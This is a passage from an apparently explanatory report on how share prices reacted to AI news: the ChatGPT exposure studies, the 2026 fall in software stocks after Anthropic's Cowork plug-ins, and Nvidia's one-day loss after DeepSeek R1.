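Exposure through core tasks had a 75% larger effect on share returns than exposure overall, which suggests that investors expected AI to replace workers more than help them. Analysts' forecasts are consistent with this. Dessaint (2025), discussing the study at a conference, noted that analysts raised their earnings forecasts for exposed companies but not their sales forecasts, as one would expect if the gain came from lower costs.

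An occupation one standard deviation (about 21 percentage points) more exposed to AI than average also had 8% fewer job postings and 0.6% lower hourly wages after ChatGPT's release. When all the exposure came from core tasks, the effect on postings was two thirds larger and the effect on wages was about twice as large.

The job data end in 2023, when few employers can have reorganised their work around ChatGPT. Technology companies, which employ many people in exposed jobs, were also cutting staff after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Eisfeldt and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared occupations within the same company, so shrinking industries can't explain it, but a company might still have had other reasons to hire fewer programmers.

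### What else could explain the gap

The most serious weakness is that the main test covers one event. Eisfeldt and colleagues get similar results with windows of one or three weeks, but other news at the time may also have favoured office-based companies. On the day of ChatGPT's release, US Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell signalled that interest-rate rises would soon slow, and the Nasdaq Composite index rose by more than 4%. More exposed companies tend to have fewer physical assets and higher valuations relative to their assets, so they may have gained more from the prospect of lower rates. A gap of about 4% over the window remains after controlling for valuation and similar traits, so interest rates probably don't explain all of it.

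Investors in December 2022 also had no exposure scores, because the scoring rules appeared in March 2023 and the company scores in May. To produce the gap, they would have had to judge quickly, from general knowledge, which companies employed staff whose work AI could do.

The study deals fairly well with the related worry that the most exposed companies are simply technology companies. Industry explains only 31% of the differences in exposure, and the gap in returns was about as large between companies in the same industry. Leaving out the information and professional-services sectors did not shrink it. That test keeps chipmakers, which count as manufacturers, but another controls for a Goldman Sachs list of AI beneficiaries that includes them. With controls for that list and other measures of AI products, the extra return for a company one standard deviation more exposed than average fell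 only from 1.7 to 1.4 percentage points.

The scores are educated guesses. A language model judged each task from a one-sentence description, although human raters largely agreed with it on a sample. The 50% threshold and the half score for indirect exposure are also judgment calls. Random errors in the scores would usually make a real gap look smaller rather than create a false one. A systematic error could create a false gap, for example if the scores mostly picked out companies with highly paid staff.

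Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and found that exposure scores explain "some, but far from all" of the differences in AI use between occupations and tasks. Schubert said at the Atlanta Fed session that any estimate of exposure is out of date almost immediately because the models keep improving.

### Later models and AI agents

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used share prices to identify which companies are exposed to AI. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 400 models, to measure how fast AI use grew each week from January 2024 to April 2026. A company counts as highly exposed if its shares tend to do well in weeks when AI use grows quickly.

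Around major model releases, shares of the most exposed companies beat those of the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. This gives some support to the ChatGPT result, but after the usual adjustments the gap is 0.9% and only weakly significant. The most exposed companies led by an average of 0.60% a week over the whole period, and still led by 0.34% a week when the weeks of major releases are excluded. Technology shares account for some of this, since controlling for chip companies' returns cuts the 0.60% lead to 0.35%. In developed markets outside the United States, the lead was about 0.10% a week, or 1.3% a quarter. European Central Bank research described in EconoTimes' *European firms with AI exposure earn higher stock returns, ECB finds* (2026) found the same quarterly figure, though companies can be exposed to AI through their products as well as their staff.

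The earlier study by Eisfeldt and colleagues found that analytical jobs were the most exposed to AI and that investors rewarded companies with many employees in those jobs. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, by contrast, found that jobs heavy in analysis are concentrated in companies whose shares respond less well to growth in AI use, while jobs that involve persuading or instructing people are concentrated in companies whose shares respond better. Existing exposure scores explained less than 2% of the differences between occupations in the Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski measure.

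In 2022 investors may have seen analysts and programmers as a cost that AI would reduce, but by 2026 they may have feared that AI would replace what those workers' employers sell. The method can also make an industry's fortunes look like investors' judgement of its jobs. Health companies had among the least favourable exposures, so any occupation common in health care also gets an unfavourable result, whatever AI can do for it.

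Other evidence from 2026 suggests that investors now worry more about revenue. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined 31 companies around news about AI agents, which carry out multi-step work with little supervision. Share prices fell most where agents threatened the company's own revenue, but the sample is very small. Sudheer Chava of Georgia Tech, moderating the Atlanta Fed session, said that shares in many of the data-rich companies once expected to gain had fallen in February and March, when new tools from Anthropic and OpenAI entered their markets. Shares in companies that sell software to other employers were among those that fell.

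*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) gives the wage-saving argument more support. It measures how each company's shares moved with the use of AI agents and compares this with 34.8 million job postings. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, in September 2025, companies whose shares tended to rise more with agent use had lower growth in job postings. A difference of one standard deviation in this measure went with 4.7% lower growth over six months. The difference came from junior and mid-level jobs, with no significant change for senior ones. This is what one would expect if investors foresaw savings on labour.

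This study also conflicts with Eisfeldt and colleagues on one point, because scores based on job tasks did little to predict which companies would cut postings. Its own measure is weak in two ways: it estimates each company's exposure from only 26 weeks of returns, and OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, much of it by developers. Companies more exposed to agents have not yet had clearly higher share returns.

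### Whether employers are saving on wages

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed ones, while more experienced workers kept their jobs. Pay changed little. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed Danish companies that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, their employment had fallen 11% relative to that of companies without AI, after adjusting for earlier trends. The companies using AI hired fewer people but did not lay off more, and wages stayed the same.

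*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, reached the opposite result. It measured exposure using records of what people ask Claude to do instead of theoretical scores, and found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023 and no effect on employment. Shareholders would gain from either lower pay or fewer junior hires, but a company saves much more by paying all its exposed staff less than by hiring fewer juniors.

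The Danish result is a particular problem for the share-price evidence because the whole effect came from companies with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which are rarely listed on a stock market. Larger companies, the kind whose shares rose after ChatGPT's release, showed no such effect. Large employers may need longer to reorganise. Bick and colleagues found that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI, which would mean that much of the saving investors began to price in 2022 is still to come.

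## The fall in software shares in early 2026

Employers with fewer desk workers buy fewer software licences, and in early 2026 investors began to fear for the companies that sell them. The S&P 500 software and services index, which tracks large American companies in the industry, fell by more than 26% between late January and its lowest point in April, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). Many investors blamed new office tools from Anthropic for the fall. But analysts had raised their profit forecasts for the same companies just before the selling peaked in early February.

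### From Cowork to the falls of 3 February

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January as a preview for Mac users with its Max subscription. The user gives Claude access to a folder and sets a task, and Claude plans the work and does it by reading, editing and creating files. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) gives the examples of making an expenses spreadsheet from screenshots and drafting a report from rough notes. Within a week, shares in Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, fell 16%, and shares in Adobe and Salesforce each fell more than 11%, according to The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022*.

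Later that month some of the industry's largest companies published weak results. Microsoft's shares fell 10% on 29 January. ServiceNow, which sells software for personnel and IT departments, also fell 10% after its report, and the German company SAP fell 15%, according to Bloomberg (2026).

On Friday 30 January, Anthropic added 11 plug-ins to Cowork. Each bundles instructions, commands and connections to data that prepare Claude for a particular kind of work. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists one for sales, one for finance and a legal one that reviews documents and flags risks. Software shares fell most sharply on the following Tuesday, 3 February.

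| Company | Business | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Legal documents for small businesses | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal research, tax software and news | 16% |
| RELX | Legal, scientific and risk information | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Information for lawyers, doctors and accountants | 13% |
| Omnicom | Advertising | 11.2% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |

The figures for Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer come from Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*, and the others from Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). The widely reported 18% fall in Thomson Reuters shares was measured before the market closed.

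The S&P 500 fell only 0.84% that day, so the wider market explains little of these losses. The timing is harder to explain, because the plug-ins were public by Friday and investors could have sold that afternoon or on Monday. Many probably reacted on Tuesday to commentary and other people's selling as well as to the product.

### How much the sector lost

News reports put the losses at anywhere from under $300 billion to $1 trillion because they counted different companies and different days. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a figure for one day, while ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* and a Reuters report by Singh and Ahmed cover about a week. Bloomberg covers a wider group of companies.

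| Loss | Companies | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than $285 billion | S&P software and services index | 3 February | *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* |
| $830 billion | S&P 500 software and services index | six trading days to 4 February | ITPro |
| about $1 trillion | S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January to 5 February | Singh and Ahmed |
| $611 billion | 164 software, financial and asset-management companies | 2 to 6 February | Bloomberg |

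The $830 billion loss that ITPro reports must cover the six straight daily falls it mentions, which began on 28 January, although ITPro attributes the loss to a week in which the index fell nearly 5%. If a 4% fall on 3 February erased $285 billion, the index was worth about $7 trillion, and a 5% fall would have erased only about $350 billion.

The two largest totals therefore include the $357 billion that Microsoft lost on 29 January, the day before Anthropic released the plug-ins. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026) ranks that loss as the second-largest one-day loss in stock-market history. Without it, the trillion-dollar total falls to about $640 billion, and some of the remainder also had other causes. The $611 billion total leaves out January but is reduced by a partial recovery on Friday 6 February.

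### How the selling spread

On 4 February the Nifty IT index of Indian technology companies fell 5.9%, its sharpest one-day drop since March 2020 (Sethuraman, 2026, *Worst week in 4 months*). Companies such as Wipro and HCL earn much of their money by billing clients for the hours their staff spend writing and maintaining software. If AI does part of that work, clients pay for fewer hours.

Investors also sold shares in firms that lend to software companies. Singh and Ahmed report that shares in Blue Owl, which manages private loans and other investments, were heading for an eleventh straight daily fall on 5 February. Blue Owl said software made up 8% of the assets it manages. Losing even a quarter of that money would reduce the total by only 2%, although clients might also withdraw funds out of fear.

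Some of the selling had little to do with AI. Bitcoin fell 13% on 5 February, and gold and silver were falling too. Traders told Reuters that investors who had borrowed to buy had to sell whatever they could. Other investors had been moving money out of technology since the autumn. Reuters' *US software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026) reports that between late October and early February, energy, materials, industrial and consumer-staples shares each rose at least 10%, while the technology sector fell about 10%.

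Investors became alarmed again later in the month. On 20 February Anthropic released a tool that finds and repairs security flaws in software, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell. Two days later a small research firm, Citrini Research, published an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It imagined a near future in which AI agents have taken over so many white-collar jobs that consumer spending collapses, but stated clearly that this was not a prediction (DePorre, 2026). The essay singled out food delivery and credit-card companies, and shares in both industries fell on Monday 23 February, according to The Edge Singapore. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies lost more than 800 points. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this was perhaps the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

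Anthropic also wrote that Monday that its coding agent could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language that runs mostly on IBM's mainframe computers. IBM's shares fell 13%, their largest one-day fall since October 2000, and were down 27% for the month (Vlastelica, 2026, *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*). Less than three weeks earlier, IBM had been almost unchanged for the year, and WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork’s Debut* (2026) had named it a likely winner because companies would need help fitting AI into their old systems. AI that rewrites COBOL cheaply could free IBM's customers to leave, or it could bring IBM more consulting work.

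The trading firm Citadel Securities answered the Citrini essay the next day with *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, in which Flight (2026) noted that job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier. This is good evidence that AI had not yet destroyed demand for programmers, but investors were worried about 2028, and current postings are of little use in predicting demand that far ahead.

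Software shares recovered a little on 24 February, when Anthropic announced that Claude would work with products from several of the companies whose shares investors had been selling. Anthropic's *Cowork and plugins for teams across the enterprise* (2026) lists connections to FactSet, LegalZoom and Docusign, and plug-ins built by the London Stock Exchange Group, S&P Global and Salesforce's Slack. Thomson Reuters had rebuilt its legal assistant with Anthropic's tools. The news made it less likely that Claude would replace these products outright. But an analyst who can get FactSet's data through Claude may no longer need to open FactSet, so it remained unclear how much these companies could charge. Software shares fell again, and the index reached its low in April.

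### Why prices can fall before profits do

Many business software companies charge per user, or "seat". Suppose a customer pays $1,000 a year for each of 500 employees, or $500,000. If AI lets 400 people do the same work, the bill drops to $400,000, even if the software has improved. The supplier would have to raise its price by 25% to make up the difference, or start charging for work that AI agents do in its system. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the asset manager Schroders, cited this threat to per-user pricing in the Reuters report of 3 February.

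The loss would appear in reported revenue slowly. If customers sign three-year contracts with evenly spread renewal dates, and each cuts 20% of its seats at renewal, revenue falls by about 3% in the first year and by the full 20% after three years, ignoring any growth from new customers.

Investors also worried that customers might use AI to write their own software. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, did this in December 2025, when it replaced a system for managing web pages and saved tens of thousands of dollars in fees. The supplier, Sanity, replied that its product also helped people work together in ways that Cursor's replacement could not easily match. Investors worried too that AI might make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. A company often stays with a product because its staff know how to use it, but an AI agent can learn a different one quickly.

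A small risk of this kind can have a large effect on a share price. If a software company will produce $5 of cash per share next year, and that cash will grow at 4% a year after that, the share is worth 5 / (0.09 − 0.04) = $100 at a discount rate of 9%.

Now suppose that, starting the year after next, there is a 2% chance each year that AI makes the product obsolete and the cash stops for good. The cash still grows by 4% a year while the company survives, but the expected cash grows by only 1.92%, because 1.04 × 0.98 = 1.0192. The share is then worth 5 / (0.09 − 0.0192), or about $71. The price has fallen by 29%, even though analysts have no reason to change their forecasts of next year's profit.

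| Investors' belief | Cash expected next year | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of obsolescence | $5.00 | $100 |
| 2% yearly risk, starting after next year | $5.00 | $71 |
| 2% yearly risk, starting at once | $4.90 | $69 |
| No risk, but growth of 2% instead of 4% | $5.00 | $71 |
| No risk, but a discount rate of 11% instead of 9% | $5.00 | $71 |

By the same method, a yearly obsolescence risk of only about 1.7%, or 16% over ten years, would account for the index's 26% fall. An investor could accept that risk estimate and still expect most software companies to be fine. The last two rows show that slower growth or a higher required return would have lowered the price by the same amount.

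Good results could do little to calm this kind of fear. Thomson Reuters raised its dividend on 5 February and reported results roughly in line with forecasts, but its shares fell another 5.6%. Ben Snider, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, said that near-term earnings would be "in many cases insufficient to disprove the long-term downside risk".

### Overdue repricing or panic?

Some investors thought the shares had been too expensive for years. Ingrid Curtis, who runs the AI engineering company Sparq, said in the WTOP article that the market was repricing a business model that "depended on customers having no alternatives". The decline had begun long before the plug-ins. By early February, Salesforce was 48% below its record of December 2024, and ServiceNow was 57% below its peak of January 2025. Salesforce traded at 14 times its expected profit for the next year, compared with a ten-year average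 of 46. In the example above, a price of 46 times next year's cash would require growth of almost 7% a year forever, which few companies achieve.

Lenders may have noticed the danger earlier. Credit Benchmark, which collects the internal credit assessments of more than 40 financial institutions, found that software companies' credit risk had been rising since 2023, and linked the rise to the arrival of ChatGPT. But interest rates had also risen steeply by then, and many software companies carry a lot of debt, so AI may not be the main reason.

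One argument that investors panicked is that the product was modest. The plug-ins were a preview, made up of files that any customer could edit. According to DIGIT, Anthropic warned that licensed lawyers should check the legal plug-in's output before anyone relied on it. Morningstar pointed out that the plug-in helped companies' own legal departments review contracts and had nothing to do with legal research, the core of what Thomson Reuters and RELX sell to lawyers. Its analysts did not change their estimates of what the three publishers' shares were worth. Morningstar had its own stake in the question, because it also sells data and its shares fell 9% that day.

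Legal work brought in only 10–13% of operating profit at RELX and Wolters Kluwer, whose shares fell 14% and 13%. If a dollar of legal profit was worth about as much as a dollar of other profit, these falls were roughly equal to the entire value of their legal businesses. At Thomson Reuters, where legal work supplied 45% of profit, the 16% fall was equivalent to losing about a third of the legal business. A contract-review tool alone can hardly justify falls of this size. Investors must have been thinking of what Anthropic might release next for scientific publishing, tax or risk data, or they were selling without much thought.

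There is also evidence that some investors sold carelessly. One fund manager told Singh and Ahmed that investors had "a sell-everything mindset". Bets against the main software fund, the iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV), stood at 19% of its available shares, close to a record. Hedge funds had cut their net holdings of software to less than 3% of their exposure, from 18% in 2023. Small investors, by contrast, bought more software shares between the start of the year and 18 February than in any comparable period on record, according to Citadel Securities' *Outpacing Change* (2026).

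Most of the people who defended software companies had a commercial interest in doing so. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the fear "the most illogical thing in the world", because an intelligent machine would use existing tools instead of reinventing them. Information Age reports that Mike Cannon-Brookes, who runs the software company Atlassian, said AI was great for its business after its shares had fallen about 70% in a year. Even if AI does use existing tools, companies that charge per user could lose revenue, because an AI agent that uses Salesforce all day may need one licence where ten salespeople needed ten.

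### What the companies reported later in 2026

Analysts raised their forecast for 2026 earnings growth in the S&P 500 software and services sector from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% by early October, Jose reports. The sector's shares began to recover in late June and then had their best quarter since the spring of 2020. On 6 October the sector's index was up 5% for the year, compared with 87.5% for an index of chip companies.

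*Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that IGV rose 41% between 13 April and 12 October. Better profit forecasts explain only a little of this, since raising expected growth from 13.8% to 20.6% increases expected 2026 profits by about 6%. The fund and the index hold somewhat different companies, but that can't explain such a large gap. Most of the rise came from investors paying more for each dollar of expected profit, just as most of the fall had come from their paying less.

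Cybersecurity is the clearest case of investors expecting AI to hurt companies that it went on to help. They sold these shares in February because AI could now find and fix security flaws. By October, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had all more than doubled since the start of the year. Anthropic's Mythos model had made companies more worried about attacks, and an analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) said investors now saw security products as a "critical requirement for AI adoption".

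Salesforce is a better test of the fear that customers will need fewer software seats, because it sells mainly to sales and customer-service departments, where companies are already trying out AI agents.

| | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $11.35 billion, up 11% | $11.63 billion, up 13% |
| Analysts' forecast | $11.32 billion | $11.47 billion |
| Share move | more than +20% | more than −10% after hours |

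Salesforce's shares soared after the smaller surprise but sank after the larger one. Stenlund (2026), in *Dömdes ut som dinosaurier*, attributes the jump partly to a wider partnership with Anthropic that Salesforce also announced in August. On 2 December, Salesforce forecast revenue of $12.14–12.29 billion for the next quarter, below the $12.34 billion analysts expected, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*. It also expected its contracted revenue for the following 12 months to grow by 9%, below analysts' forecast of 11%.

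Revenue growth of 13% also makes the December quarter look better than it was. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) notes that $470 million of the revenue came from Informatica, a data company that Salesforce did not yet own a year earlier. Without Informatica, revenue grew by only 8–9%. The forecast of 8–10% growth for the next quarter is therefore less of a slowdown than it seems, since most of the year-earlier quarter will also include Informatica. Net income fell 2.5% and free cash flow fell by a third. Earnings per share still rose 13% because Salesforce had about 14% fewer shares.

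These figures show slower growth at a large company, with no sign of customers leaving in large numbers. Chief executive Marc Benioff told analysts that seats were "durable" and that Salesforce had lengthened its contracts with customers of every kind. Longer contracts protect revenue, but they also mean that a customer with fewer staff must wait longer to cut its seats.

How much a good year should reassure investors depends on what they feared. Suppose an investor thought in February that there was a 50% chance that a company faced a 2% yearly risk of obsolescence, and a 50% chance that it faced none. If the company comes through the year unharmed, the investor should lower the chance that the risk exists only to 49.5%. That investor should learn little from either the results or the rebound in the shares. An investor who expected customers to cut seats at once has learned much more, because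 even a 3% loss of revenue in the first year would have made results like those of August and December harder to achieve.

By late autumn, some investors had begun to treat software as a refuge from AI shares. On 22 October the Nasdaq 100 fell 2.8%, while Adobe gained about 5% and Salesforce 3% (Moadel, 2026, *Adobe Jumps 5% as Beaten-Down Software Names Rebound Despite Risk-Off Day*). Before Salesforce's December results, the analyst Gil Luria told MarketWatch that even a modest success would remind investors that not all technology companies were "at the whims of the AI trade". The fall that followed showed that a small disappointment was enough to revive investors' doubts.

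Ehsan suggests watching how many seats customers keep and whether existing customers spend more each year. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test to come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres may make AI coding a bigger threat to software companies. By the middle of that year, about half of the three-year contracts in force when Anthropic released Cowork will have come up for renewal.

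## The one-day fall in chip shares after DeepSeek, January 2025

A year before investors sold software shares, a new AI model led them to sell shares in the companies that supply AI's computing power. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday 27 January 2025, erasing $589 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Investors were reacting to R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek that seemed to match OpenAI's best model at a fraction of the cost. But R1 had been public for a week, and DeepSeek's low figure for training costs for a month.

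### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, described its V3 model in late December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million. This figure is 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip working for an hour) multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality, took about eleven times as many GPU hours (30.84 million) on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

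DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, having trained V3 further to reason through a problem before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a score of 79.8% on a mathematics competition for American high-school students, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. Anyone could download the model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also sold access at $0.55 per million input tokens, about one twenty-seventh of the $15 OpenAI charged for o1-preview. DeepSeek later disclosed that the extra training for R1 had cost only $294,000.

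A newcomer would have needed far more than $5.6 million to build V3 from nothing. The $5.576 million covers only the final training run, and DeepSeek's report states that it excludes earlier research and experiments. Because the figure is based on an assumed rental price for chips, it also leaves out salaries and the price of buying a computing cluster. DeepSeek may also have benefited from OpenAI's spending. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) recounts that on 29 January OpenAI suggested DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", meaning that it had trained on their output.

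However, the number of GPU hours was believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas for the computing a model needs and predicted about 2.5 million hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 takes little computing to train for its size, mainly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, to process each token. DeepSeek had engineered its model well, but the result fit known patterns, and a specialist could have checked this in December.

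### Nvidia's shares before, during and after the fall

Nvidia's shares closed at a record high on 6 January, ten days after the V3 report. They also rose in the first days after R1's release. On 21 January, OpenAI, Oracle and others announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres. This was good news for Nvidia and may have hidden an early reaction to R1.

Nvidia's shares fell 3% on Friday 24 January. On Sunday DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to Zhao's *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2025). Nvidia opened on Monday at $124.80, down from Friday's close of $142.62, so about three quarters of the day's loss came before regular trading began.

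| Shares or index | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|
| Broadcom (chips) | −17.4% |
| Nvidia (chips) | −17.0% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Meta | +1.9% |

Broadcom's figure comes from IDNFinancials' *Nvidia loses nearly USD 600 billion in market capitalisation due to DeepSeek* and the others from Taboga. Fortune (2025) reported falls of more than 15% for the chip manufacturer TSMC and nearly 8% for ASML, which makes chip-making machines. It also reported that Broadcom fell more than 19%, so its figures may date from before the close. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro, which build or run data centres with Nvidia's chips, each lost at least 8.7%, according to NBC DFW. Gard (2025) explains in *AI Stocks Tumble on China’s DeepSeek AI Advances* that investors also sold utilities, because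 they had expected data centres to need much more electricity.

The next table shows Nvidia's closing price. The daily prices are from StatMuse and Stocknear's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*, and the April low and June record are from news reports.

| Date in 2025 | Closing price | Compared with 24 January |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | $149.43 | +5% |
| 23 January | $147.22 | +3% |
| 24 January | $142.62 | |
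| 27 January | $118.42 | −17% |
| 28 January | $128.99 | −10% |
| 3 February | $116.66 | −18% |
| 10 March | $106.98 | −25% |
| April low | about $94 | −34% |
| 9 June | $142.63 | one cent higher |
| 25 June | $154.31 | +8% |

Nvidia regained 44% of the loss the next day but gave up that gain within a week. On 18 February the shares briefly traded above $143, and The Japan Times (2025) declared the panic over. But they did not close above their pre-DeepSeek price until 9 June, nineteen weeks after the fall. That delay is weak evidence of DeepSeek's effect, because the shares had nearly recovered in February before falling again. Quartz's *Nvidia stock hits a record* attributes the second decline, which lasted until April, partly to Chinese competition and partly to US trade restrictions and a wider retreat from technology shares.

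### Fewer chips per task, or more tasks?

Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters on the day of the fall that DeepSeek could reduce demand for chips, since building AI might no longer take massive computing power. The opposing argument is that cheaper AI gets used more. Economists call the extreme case, where greater efficiency raises total use of a resource, the Jevons paradox.

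Suppose customers run 1,000 tasks a day on 100 chips. If a better model needs a tenth of the computing per task, the same work takes ten chips. Demand for chips then falls unless customers run at least 10,000 tasks a day.

The growth in use depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price of a task and the computing it needs both fall tenfold, and the elasticity is e, use grows by a factor of 10ᵉ and the number of chips needed changes by a factor of 10ᵉ / 10.

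| Elasticity | Tasks per day | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.5 | about 3,200 | 32 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1.11 | about 12,900 | 129 |
| 1.5 | about 31,600 | 316 |

The value of 1.11 comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which studied how customers on OpenRouter responded when suppliers of the same open-weight model charged different prices. A customer can switch suppliers without using any more AI, so this estimate is higher than the elasticity for the whole market. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, but could still occur over years, since companies need time to find new uses. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also found that overall demand responds little to price, although some very cheap models attracted enough extra use to raise total consumption.

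Both arguments need adjusting before they apply to DeepSeek. R1's price was one twenty-seventh of o1-preview's, but that doesn't mean it needed one twenty-seventh of the chips, because OpenAI's price included an unknown profit margin. V3's famous cost figure was for training. A lab that learns to train a model with a tenth of the computing power can buy fewer chips or keep its budget and train a much better model. The second choice seems more likely because several labs are competing to have the best model.

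Nvidia's Jensen Huang also expected demand to hold up. According to Fortune, he said investors had responded to R1 as if "AI is finished", when models would still need a great deal of computing for the later stages of training. Huang had an obvious interest in this view, but R1 illustrates part of his argument, since a model that reasons at length before answering uses more computing per question than one that answers immediately.

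### Spending and use after January 2025

The large technology companies did not cut their spending plans in the weeks after the fall, and the capital spending that Wachter and Wachter tracked kept rising steeply into 2026. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

AI use grew even faster. OpenRouter's customers processed 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release, 7.5 trillion in the same week a year later and 58 trillion in a week of July 2026. Use of four leading American labs' closed models grew nearly fortyfold over those eighteen months, though their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use and was gaining customers, so these figures probably overstate overall market growth.

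Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, even though the price of any given level of ability fell steeply. Many customers moved to better models instead of paying less for the old ones. Much of the growth in use therefore probably came from what the new models could do, and it might have happened without DeepSeek. The pessimists were still wrong about the outcome, because they had assumed that customers would want the same AI for less money.

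### Why the price moved a week late

The simplest explanation for the timing is that investors who had never read a paper on AI heard of DeepSeek over the weekend of 25 January, when its app reached the top of the download chart. No new technical paper appeared that weekend. Investors who already knew about R1 also had a new reason to sell, because they could expect others to sell once they heard about it.

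It is hard to tell how much of this attention came before the fall. Zhao reports that American searches for DeepSeek peaked on 28 January, the day after the fall, so some people must have searched because of the news about Nvidia. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) places the peak of public interest on 27 January, but it bases that date partly on the share-price fall.

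Some useful information did arrive late, because DeepSeek had reported its own test scores and outsiders needed a few days to try the model. By 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in one version of the Chatbot Arena ranking, which is based on users' votes between anonymous answers. Investors who waited for such confirmation before selling were careful rather than slow, but their caution can't explain why the V3 report had no visible effect on Nvidia's shares in the ten days after it appeared.

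The pattern of share price moves suggests that investors had lowered their expectations of demand for chips. Meta and Amazon, which spend heavily on chips and could save money if AI needed fewer of them, both rose. They should have fallen if investors had simply been selling technology shares in general. Zhao's event study found a similar split among American companies between 21 and 28 January. AI developers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6% on average, after adjusting for the market and for traits such as company size. Companies that had discussed generative AI in earlier earnings calls, and so were likely to use it, gained 1.2% relative to those that had not.

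The gain in AI users' shares did not reverse over the following month, so it is less likely to have been a burst of excitement. It was worth about $200 billion, roughly a third of what Nvidia alone lost in a day. A real fall in the cost of AI should benefit users by more than $200 billion, but many of them are consumers or private companies with no share price. The window also included the Stargate announcement and the first week of a new US presidency, so the 1.2% gain may not all be due to DeepSeek.

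The 17% fall in Nvidia's shares would be reasonable if investors saw about a one-in-three chance that the company's future profits would be half as large as they had thought, even if they didn't expect chip sales to collapse. When Nvidia's customers then kept to their spending plans, investors could reasonably lower their estimate of that chance, and the price would recover much as it did by mid-February. The recovery is therefore poor evidence that the fall was a mistake, although Confino (2025) reported in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* that Wall Street analysts were already calling the fall "overdone" the next day.

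Crowded holdings may have made the fall larger. Nvidia's shares had risen more than 170% in 2024 and accounted for about 22% of that year's gain in the S&P 500, according to Fitzhugh, so many funds owned them and had profits to protect. Investors traded 819 million Nvidia shares on 27 January, about four times the average of the previous four trading days. Such heavy trading could mean that many holders rushed to sell at once, or that investors disagreed sharply about the news. If forced selling had been the main cause, the price should have recovered and stayed up, but Nvidia closed lower a week later than on the day of the fall.

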